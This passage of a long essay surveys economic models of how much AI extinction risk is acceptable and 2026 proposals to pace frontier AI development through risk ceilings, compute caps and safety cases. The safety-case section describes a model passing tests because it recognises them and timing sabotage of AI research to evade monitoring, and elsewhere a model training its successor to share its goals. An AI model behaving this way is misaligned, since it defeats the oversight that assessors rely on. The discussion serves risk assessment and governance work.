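Unlike extra wealth, extra years of life don't have diminishing returns in this model. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units". At the higher curvatures, nearly all the case for taking a large risk therefore comes from AI's medical benefits. If AI halves mortality, replacing 10 percent growth with infinite wealth changes the cut-off for acceptable risk by less than two percentage points.

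The 29 percent figure also depends on there being no safer way to get the same medicine. If narrower AI systems, or ordinary research over a few more decades, could also halve mortality, the dangerous system's only benefit would be halving it sooner.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones's first paper treats the risk as fixed. His second, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and examines what share of national income should go to reducing the danger. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, Americans gave up roughly 4 percent of GDP in reduced economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

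In the main scenario, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and the danger arrives in ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, or about $13,000 per American per year. This lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best share to spend each year is 8.3 percent of GDP.

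Because these inputs are guesses, Jones ran ten million simulations with different ones, including initial risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. These results don't count future generations. Adding one the size of the present population raises the share in the main scenario to 29.5 percent.

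The weak point in these calculations is the effectiveness of safety spending. Gan (2026) observes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a given amount of safety research provides.

### Bostrom's case that waiting costs lives

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about extinction from AI. Yet in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds far more risk acceptable than Jones usually does. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as a year of life now.

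About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares developing AI to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely and live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

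Those figures compare launching immediately with never launching. Developers could also wait while safety research lowers the risk, so Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates the best delay. The simplest version of its model gives the following delays.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
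| By 1% of its level | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| By 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| By 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

About one person in 40 here dies during each year of waiting and misses the chance of a very long life. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people die in that year, and each loses an 80 percent chance of a long life, which is also a loss of 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best delay is only eight months. If the initial risk is 50 percent, waiting a year gains 5 points and loses 1.25, and the best delay is nine years.

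Waiting is best when the risk is high and safety research is making progress against it. Discounting the future strengthens the case for waiting, because the centuries of extra life then count for less. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, if safety research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch when the risk is 50 percent or more. A medical breakthrough that didn't need superintelligence would also favor longer delays, because fewer people would die while waiting.

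Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the year after that, and more slowly from then on. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best pause before deployment is 1.3 years. He would also let test results affect the date, so that developers wait longer to deploy a system that keeps failing.

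Even the longer delays leave risks far above anything a regulator of reactors or aircraft would consider accepting. In a version with discounting and some aversion to gambling with one's lifespan, an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth a year leads to a launch after 8.4 years, when there is still a 20.6 percent chance that everyone dies. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who counts Bostrom among the people who have influenced him most, calls the paper's support for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that an overall answer must take other factors into account, and he leaves future generations for later work.

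### What changes when future generations count

If people not yet born count, extinction would mean the loss of far more than eight billion lives, and a delay would lose very little by comparison. Suppose that humanity could otherwise last another million years (an invented figure). A ten-year delay gives up at most one part in 100,000 of that future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. For the people in Bostrom's model, who start from a 50 percent risk, the same delay must lower the risk by about 13 points. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

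Jones's model gives a similar result for wealth. When AI brings infinite consumption but no longer lives, and *γ* = 2, the cut-off is

*δ*\* = 1/7 × *r* / (*r* + 0.02)

where *r* is the total yearly discount and 0.02 is growth without AI. At *r* = 2 percent this gives the 7.1 percent in the table above. At 0.55 percent it gives 3.1 percent, at 0.1 percent it gives 0.7 percent, and it approaches zero as the planner comes to care equally about all generations. Ordinary growth will eventually make people nearly as well off as the singularity would, and a patient planner doesn't mind the wait.

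Longer lives reverse this result too. With a total discount of 0.55 percent before AI, halving mortality raises the cut-off from 3.1 percent to 91 percent, because every later generation also lives longer. Jones explains this with a simpler case. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population is permanently twice as large. A planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve that.

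This calculation assumes that mortality without AI stays at 1 percent forever. If people could find the same treatments more safely within the next few hundred years, only the generations living before then would gain from taking the risk. A planner who cares about the next ten thousand years should account for that possibility.

### Risk from waiting and risk from progress

These calculations all weigh a benefit against the danger of going ahead. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) question whether someone who cares only about survival should even want slower technological development. Their answer depends on the source of the danger, which they categorize much as Gan does.

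State risk comes from technologies that already exist, such as nuclear weapons, and builds up every year. If progress stops while that risk is above zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level and so reduces the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might well be lower than it is today, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

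Growth can also reduce state risk indirectly, because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk may then rise before it falls, as pollution does in some models of economic development. In one simulation, the risk today is 0.1 percent a year and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

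Transition risk comes from progress itself, for instance from switching on a new kind of system for the first time. The effect of speed on the total risk depends on how it changes the yearly risk. Suppose one stage of development takes ten years at a risk of 1 percent a year, or roughly 10 percentage points in total, and developers then double their speed and finish in five years.

| If doubling the speed makes the yearly risk | Total over the stage |
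|---|---|
| Stay at 1% | About 5 points |
| Double to 2% | About 10 points |
| Quadruple to 4% | About 20 points |

Jones's models correspond to the middle row, where speed doesn't change the total. The danger of losing control of AI may be closer to the bottom row, because safety work takes time, as Carlsmith argues, and going twice as fast leaves less time for it at each step.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for acceleration is about technology as a whole. They note that advancing vaccines while discouraging tools for making pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up everything together. By the same reasoning, speeding up AI ahead of the defenses against it could increase total risk. They add that their results generally assume governments respond sensibly to danger, and that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. In a December 2025 version of the paper,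 they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. That is a good reason to reject permanent stagnation, but it doesn't determine how fast to build the next AI model.

### Unknown probabilities and the special badness of extinction

Nobody knows the probability that these calculations depend on. Jones says that some of his values for it are "completely made up", and small changes can reverse the answer. In another version of his model, the planner chooses how long to run the AI, which raises consumption by 10 percent a year at a yearly risk of 1 percent. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption. The planner stops when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the ratio of growth to risk.

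Under logarithmic utility, the planner turns the AI off after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. With *γ* = 2, the planner turns it off after 4.5 years, when people are 57 percent richer and have faced a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the ratio of yearly growth to yearly risk is only 5. A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption from the start, which exceeds that ratio, so the planner never turns the AI on, even with logarithmic utility.

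Experts can't confidently estimate the actual risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. If these figures are treated as the risk of a single decision to proceed, the median is almost exactly Jones's cut-off for *γ* = 2, assuming AI doesn't lengthen lives, and the mean is more than three times as high. A separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried, so a simple average may not be a good guide.

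The defense of these calculations is that a cut-off is useful even when the risk is unknown, because it shows what a person would have to believe to support going ahead. Someone with *γ* = 3 who expects no medical gains would have to be confident that the risk is below about 2 percent, and few people can claim that confidence. Jones's conclusion about safety spending also depends less on knowing the risk. Spending something on safety was worthwhile in two-thirds of his simulations, even though they included risks as low as zero.

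Another objection is that the planner gives extinction no extra weight. Jones points out that his planner is indifferent between the certain death of a tenth of the population and a 10 percent chance that everybody dies, because each individual has a 10 percent chance of dying in both cases. Many people think the second is much worse, because it could leave nobody to mourn, rebuild and raise children. A count of each person's own years also leaves out other things people care about, such as whether their children outlive them.

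Jones accepts that this could justify more conservative cut-offs. Governments value lives individually when they regulate roads or pollution, and they rarely give much weight to the distant future. One could cite this in defence of Jones's model, but those policies never put everybody at risk at once, so regulators don't have to decide whether humanity's survival is worth more than the sum of individual lives. If it is, the 4.9 percent in the model is too high, even for someone who accepts all his other assumptions.

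### Accepting a risk on everyone's behalf

Bostrom's heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation, but a company that launches superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion people, most of whom it never asked. This argument from consent would apply even if the probabilities were known and the average person stood to gain.

People would make different choices about this risk. Jones notes that the poor have more to gain from higher consumption, so they should be more willing to gamble than the rich. In Bostrom's model, the best launch date is earlier for people who are old, sick or miserable than for those who are young and comfortable. Hundreds of millions of people may refuse a risk that is worth taking on average, and they can't opt out of it the way a patient can decline a drug.

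One reply to the objection that people have not consented to the risks of AI is that they have not consented to delay either. Someone dying of cancer could complain that more cautious people had turned down a risky operation on her behalf. Requiring everyone's agreement would also rule out airports, power stations and most other public projects, because they all put some unwilling people at risk.

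This shows that unanimous consent is too strict a test, but it doesn't make the two sides equivalent. Most people, and most legal systems, judge a company that kills someone more harshly than one that fails to invent a cure. And when a government approves a power station, the people living nearby can at least vote against that government. The argument from consent is therefore more convincing about who should make the decision than about what the limit should be.

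Economics supports a similar conclusion. Jones writes that there are "huge externalities" to what AI companies do, meaning that much of the harm falls on others, and that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research. His cut-offs are for a planner who weighs the effects on everyone, not for a company that considers only its own share of the danger, so accepting a 4.9 percent risk as reasonable would not justify letting a company decide alone to take it.

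### What people say they would accept

One way to test these numbers would be to ask people what chance of catastrophe they would accept, but most polls measure how likely people think a catastrophe is. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters might tolerate a great deal of risk, but they may equally doubt that politicians can do anything about it, or have given the pollster an answer they don't feel strongly about.

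The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94 percent of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where a passenger has a 1-in-30-million chance of dying on each flight. The university says experts estimate the risk from AI to be at least 4,000 times higher. Noetel (2026), writing for the same university, reports that nine in ten respondents said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust in AI.

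This standard is far stricter than the economists' cut-offs. A passenger would have to take about 1.5 million flights to run a 4.9 percent risk of death. But the factor of 4,000 depends on how the researchers matched AI with flying, because AI has no natural unit equivalent to a flight. It is also easy to expect a high standard of safety when nobody mentions the trade-offs. The same people might answer differently if they thought that aviation-level safety would delay a cure for cancer by twenty years.

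Experts have estimated the risks of AI more often than they have said how much risk would be acceptable. In a survey reported by UQ News (2026), experts judged 5 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to lead to catastrophic outcomes, even if governments and companies took practical precautions over the next five years. Neil Thompson, who directs the research group MIT FutureTech, said that risks at that level would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. The harms in the survey included authoritarian takeover, so the figures aren't directly comparable with a probability of extinction.

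None of these surveys included the trade in Jones's model, in which AI doubles people's life expectancy if it doesn't kill everyone. He calculates that with *γ* = 2, a planner acting for them should accept up to a 29 percent chance of extinction.

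## A ceiling of one percent existential risk per month, and how it could be checked

Jones's and Bostrom's cut-offs apply to a single decision to build advanced AI, so a regulator could not use them to supervise a company from month to month. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used for the model of racing labs, has suggested a limit that might work for this purpose. Each frontier company would have to keep its existential risk below, for example, 1 percent per month, as judged by independent assessors.

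In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) present this cap as the last of four options for slowing American companies. They published the options on August 5, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support pacing. They had spent about a week on the ideas and call them tentative.

### Four ways to slow American companies

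A frontier company uses its compute (chips, data centers and electricity) to serve customers, make its models more capable and do safety research. The group's options restrict that work in different ways.

| Option | Rule, with the group's example figures | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies stop improving frontier models, including those they use only internally | That no compute goes to improving models |
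| Minimum shares of compute | At least 70 percent serves customers, and at least 25 percent goes to safety research that the company publishes | How each company uses its chips |
| Lag on research models | Companies may use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models work on research |
| Cap on risk | Each company incurs less than 1 percent existential risk per month | The risk itself |

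The minimum shares would leave at most 5 percent of compute for capability research. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so they would check that the company had published the code and results. A company has little reason to disguise capability research as safety work if its rivals can read what it publishes. The government would also measure how fast models were improving and adjust the shares.

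The lag slows research because companies can't use their newest models to help with it. It also delays when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a simpler version. A company would file a digital fingerprint of each new model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed period, at first 10 days and perhaps eventually 90.

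Lifland and colleagues would start with a pause, replace it with either the minimum shares or the lag, and introduce the cap once assessors were ready. They think a well-run cap would be best, because the other rules limit things only loosely related to danger. Under a cap, companies would gain from jointly adopting methods that were ten times less efficient but safer, and they could advance quickly whenever they had strong evidence of safety. They admit that risk judgments are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could do more damage with this rule than with the others.

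The group had earlier proposed an international slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare describes as a policy roadmap for delaying superintelligence. In that plan, countries coordinate before the United States regulates seriously at home, while the August options put American regulation first. The group argues that American rules would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal.

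### What one percent a month adds up to

A company that runs exactly a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each month has a 0.99¹⁸ chance, about 83 percent, of avoiding one for 18 months, so its total risk is about 17 percent. If three companies do the same and their risks are independent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 percent.

| Time spent at the limit | One company | Three companies |
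|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11% | 30% |
| 18 months | 17% | 42% |
| 30 months | 26% | 60% |

If the companies share the same flawed safety method, they may fail together or not at all, and the total risk from three companies is then closer to the risk from one. Each new company raises the total because it gets its own 1 percent. A monthly limit also permits more total risk the longer development takes, which is odd for a rule meant to slow development. However, these totals are maximums, and a company might stay far below the limit for most of the period.

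None of these risks is acceptable in the usual sense of the word. A company that stays at the limit for a year runs a risk more than a thousand times the yearly risk of core damage that American regulators tolerate at a reactor, and core damage doesn't threaten humanity. Only those of Jones's cut-offs that assume nearly logarithmic utility would allow a 42 percent risk.

The cap is acceptable only compared with what the group expects without it. In the group's worked example, as Gan reports it, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent if assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. People who share that forecast can regard the cap as a large improvement, but those who put the full-speed risk at 5 percent would see a rule that permits much more danger than they expect without it.

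The group does not consider even the remaining risk acceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. On this view, one country acting alone might hold the risk to 1 percent a month while it tries to negotiate something better.

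### Gan's model of a ceiling and a deadline

A company that slows down to stay under the ceiling might lose its lead to a foreign rival. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, therefore examines whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline for development. The answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

The model covers the takeoff period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. One developer represents the whole American frontier. At full speed, it uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months.

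Capability research makes the models stronger, and stronger models speed up the research. Progress is therefore slow at first and very fast at the end, with the upper half of the capability range taking only the last three months. The monthly hazard at any moment is, in slightly simplified notation,

(*h* + *k* × *v*) / 2ᴺ

Here *h* is the state hazard, the danger per month from the existence of a model with the current capability. The step hazard is *k* × *v*, where *v* is the speed of progress and *k* is the danger of gaining each unit of capability. *N* is the stock of safety knowledge, measured by how many times it has halved the hazard. This knowledge lasts, so what researchers learn from today's model also protects against later ones.

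At the usual 5 percent of compute, safety research takes about eight months to halve the hazard. Devoting all compute to it, 20 times the usual amount, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. This is because Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute spent.

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole frontier, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, a little looser than the group's example. The deadline requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The group estimates that a rival would need those 12 months to catch up if the American frontier stopped moving.

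Gan's example then works as follows:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. This one would mean a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month.)
2. Cutting the hazard by a factor of 57 takes 5.84 halvings, because 2 multiplied by itself 5.84 times is about 57.
3. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.94 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
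4. The developer has 30 months, the 18 of normal development plus the 12 that the deadline allows.

The safety work fits, but with less room than it appears from the figures. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 34 months, and both promises could not be met under any rule. The work just fits at 0.57 times the assumed productivity. The real threshold is higher, because this calculation has the developer spending all its compute on safety, which leaves none for building the final model.

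Gan's solution is for the developer to pause capability research for a year and devote all its compute to safety research, then follow its original 18-month path. By then compute has quadrupled, so the capability research that would have taken half of the developer's compute takes only an eighth, and seven-eighths can go to safety. The developer can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes.

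At that minimum productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, and would get no services at all for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is small because much better models, running on far more chips, make the later services worth so much more.

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the developer can keep both promises with only 7.5 months of pure safety research, and can then serve customers throughout development. The five-year loss falls to 4.1 percent, and the risk is again about 8 percent.

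The ceiling alone guarantees little. If the frontier stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. The learn-first plan has low risk because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until the end. Gan points out that a limit on total hazard over the whole period would bound the probability directly and remove the odd reward for taking longer.

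Some of the benefit is available without slowing development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines moving compute from customers to safety research while leaving capability research alone. Within the paper's limit on how much service customers may lose, this cuts the risk from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the full-speed risk is lower. Also cutting capability research would improve the result by less than one percentage point under the same limit. A regulator who wants to get from 75 percent to 8 percent must either take much more from customers or wait.

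### The assumption about safety research

These results rest on judgments rather than measurements. The year of permissible delay, the 18 months and the 75 percent all come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan chose the compute shares and growth rates as illustrations.

The productivity of safety research is the model's most important and least certain input. The group guessed that a regime of risk assessments would cut the danger from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated that regime as a one-year pause at the start and calculated how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. The model therefore assumes that safety research works about as well as the group thinks. If it works half as well, a developer that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling will need 25 months of delay, more than twice what the deadline allows. If it works a quarter as well, the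 developer will need 52 months.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on its timing. At full speed, the monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A one-month pause at the start produces enough knowledge to remove about 0.119 from that total and adds only 0.002, because the first model is not very dangerous. By about month 16, a pause increases the total, because the developer's current model is itself dangerous and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

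This is awkward for a risk ceiling, because at full speed the hazard doesn't reach Gan's ceiling until month 13. A company that does nothing until then will do most of its waiting when it already has a dangerous model. Gan compared several rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting each rule's settings to each assumption.

| Rule | Effect on the probability of catastrophe across the ten versions |
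|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute | Falls by 15 to 71 percentage points |
| Pause with the freed compute going to safety research | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
| Lag on research models | Anything from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall |
| Ceiling, with the company slowing only when it reaches it | Anything from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall |

The ceiling has both the best and the worst results in the table. The rules that start safety work early are more dependable, although they don't limit risk directly. None of these rules is certain to help. If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and the lag raises it by 17.

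The deadline is also debatable. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that a lead of a few months is a poor measure of that advantage. As AI does more of the research, the speed of progress depends more on compute, so a country with far more compute could slow down and still stay ahead. If Parrack is right, the United States could delay for more than a year without losing its lead, and the ceiling would be easier to keep. The argument depends on export controls continuing to limit China's supply of chips.

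### What a safety case would have to show

Gan's model assumes that someone can measure the hazard. In practice, a company would have to persuade an assessor, usually with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators in nuclear power and aviation already write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a safety case, unlike a company's safety framework, assesses one particular system.

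Suppose a company wants to use a new model for its own AI research for one month. Its safety case might contain the following (the figures are invented).

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Using the model in this way for a month carries less than a 1 percent existential risk |
| Argument | A catastrophe happens only if the model tries to sabotage the company's work (10 percent), the monitoring misses the attempt (5 percent) and the damage becomes irreversible (50 percent). Multiplied together, these come to 0.25 percent |
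| Evidence for the 10 percent | Thousands of tests found no consistent sign of hidden goals |
| Evidence for the 5 percent | Staff planted 200 acts of sabotage, and the monitoring caught 190 |
| Evidence for the 50 percent | Security experts estimated how far the damage from one undetected act could spread |

Setting out the argument this way lets an assessor see which assumptions to challenge. The model may have behaved well because it recognized the tests, in which case the 10 percent might be 50 percent. It could also choose when to attempt sabotage, so monitoring that catches 95 percent of the sabotage planted by staff might miss half of the model's own attempts. With both changes, the risk is 12.5 percent, more than twelve times the limit, even though the evidence is the same. The argument also doesn't cover other routes to disaster, such as a foreign government stealing the model.

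Avoiding catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that a company has stayed within the ceiling. A company that runs exactly a 1 percent risk each month has a 74 percent chance of getting through 30 months without a catastrophe, and one that runs a 3 percent risk still has a 40 percent chance.

Outsiders can still catch bad arguments. METR, for example, found that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported a rating of "very low". But METR did not need to decide whether the risk was 0.9 or 1.1 percent a month, and nobody has a method for doing so. An assessor could enforce the ceiling against a company whose risk was obviously far above it, or whose argument had a major gap, but would have to rely on opinion if the risk was close to one percent.

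The choice of assessor would then matter a great deal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and finds that current assessments are less rigorous than those in established industries. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that keeping private assessors honest takes a public body with enough expertise to question their technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with such a body could do much of the assessing itself.

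AI Frontiers proposes involving insurers instead, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing body, began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical dangers. Relying on insurers could work for accidents that cost billions of dollars, but not for human extinction, because nobody would be left to file or pay a claim.

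### Westover's objections and the case for safety cases

The strongest recent criticism of this approach is *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published on the AI Futures Project's own blog. Westover objects to a version in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development until they are convinced.

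Westover first objects that deployment isn't the only danger. Even if companies could perfectly predict whether a deployment would cause harm, thieves could steal a model, or the methods for building it, from a company that had deployed nothing. Blocking deployments may also slow progress too late, which Westover compares to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

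The point about theft is less damaging to the group's August proposal, which caps all the existential risk a company incurs in a month, because an assessor could count poor security as part of that risk. The point about braking applies to both versions, and Gan's figures support it. At full speed the hazard crosses the ceiling in month 13 and reaches 24 times the ceiling by month 18, so a few months' error in the assessment would be disastrous.

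Waiting until a model looks dangerous also makes cooperation harder, according to Westover. Other companies and countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, but they can see what a company gives up by slowing down now. A sudden halt when danger is close would leave governments little time to negotiate. Companies would also have a reason to avoid releasing models or running tests in which the models might misbehave, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

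The more fundamental objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis while under great pressure to let progress continue. Westover expects companies would carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval".

If the rule is taken literally, an assessor who hasn't seen a compelling case should say no, and the rule would amount to a pause. Westover is predicting how assessors will actually behave, and the prediction is plausible because the major companies have already weakened their own promises to stop. But a compute limit is open to the same pressure, since a government that would bully an assessor could also raise the limit. Everyone would see the limit change, though, whereas a lenient reading of a long technical argument is easy to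 hide.

Westover adds that regulators could favor some companies over others, because it's hard to write a standard for such complicated arguments. They might also hold American companies back so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first. An unreliable test could well lead to both excessive delay and the predicted excess of approvals, even though the two concerns seem to conflict.

The argument for safety cases is that every simpler rule leaves out something important. A nine-month lag, for example, applies equally to a company with excellent security and a company with none. It gives neither a reason to choose a safer design, and in some versions of Gan's model it makes the world more dangerous. A safety case gives a company credit for anything that lowers the risk. It also puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the system best, and gives critics a specific argument to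 attack. *Safety cases for frontier AI* adds that companies could use safety cases for their own decisions as well as for regulators, because writing down the whole argument exposes weak points in a risk assessment.

Safety cases have these benefits even if the final percentage is not credible, so they seem more useful for stopping a company than for allowing it to proceed. The two positions are also closer than Westover's title suggests. Westover wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment and governments to use it, but does not want governments to wait for it before slowing AI development. Lifland and colleagues likewise put the risk cap last, after rules that need less preparation.

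As stopgaps, Westover suggests a six-month lag on the models used for research, a ban on research use of any model made after January 2026, or a limit on research compute. Companies would use the time to secure themselves against foreign states, and governments would seek an international ban on building more powerful AI until they knew how to build it safely. If that failed, Westover would have the United States sabotage Chinese AI development to extend its lead, which would create serious dangers of its own.

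### Capping research compute

In November the AI Futures Project turned to a rule that doesn't require measuring risk. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish how they use their compute, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and then limit the share that goes to capability research. In their example, a company cuts capability research from about two-thirds of its compute to 20 percent, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and the share for research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent.

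Each company would log every job on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours used and details such as the person, model or data involved. It would then sort the jobs, partly with AI, into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. Work that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capability research, so a company couldn't exempt it by citing its safety benefits. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it hadn't classed as capability research.

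Larsen and Dean suggest making these disclosures part of the safety framework that a company must publish under California's SB 53. A company that misreported its compute would then risk the law's penalties for false statements. They would like to strengthen the penalties later, for example by including the figures in financial disclosures.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing scheme needs this kind of record, because a company could evade almost any restriction by using unmonitored chips. The cap on risk needs it too, since an assessor who doesn't know what a company is running can hardly estimate the danger.

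Counting chip-hours is much easier than estimating the probability of extinction, but companies could still cheat by labeling capability experiments as safety work or running them on someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, concede that their basic method would not hold up under the pressure of a real slowdown. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company with a limit of 15 percent could be using 21 percent.

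Two members of the group, elifland and romeo (2026), also compared this compute limit with a lag on research models in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They find the limit about as good or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The limit slows research immediately, while the lag has more effect in the long run.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress they expect once AI does AI research, by a year. The delay is short for such a deep cut because research speed falls by less than compute does, and the compute supply keeps growing. Gan models racing labs whose research speed rises with the square root of compute, and calculates that halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22. The same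 formula gives about 25 months for a 15 percent share.

Enforcing a 15 percent limit doesn't require agreement on the probability of catastrophe, but justifying 15 percent rather than 5 or 30 requires some estimate of risk. Larsen and Dean don't claim that their figure makes the danger acceptable. They consider a year's delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up something more durable, such as the international slowdown in Plan A.

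## The 2026 campaign to pace the frontier, and who would set the pace

Campaigners have called for a pause in AI development since at least 2023, with little effect on AI companies. In the second half of 2026, people inside those companies began asking for a slowdown too. More than a thousand employees signed a public statement, Anthropic's chief executive wrote two essays supporting a slowdown, and President Donald Trump signed a safety agreement with the industry's leaders. The dispute that followed was more about who should decide how much risk is acceptable than about the level of risk itself.

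### What the employees asked for

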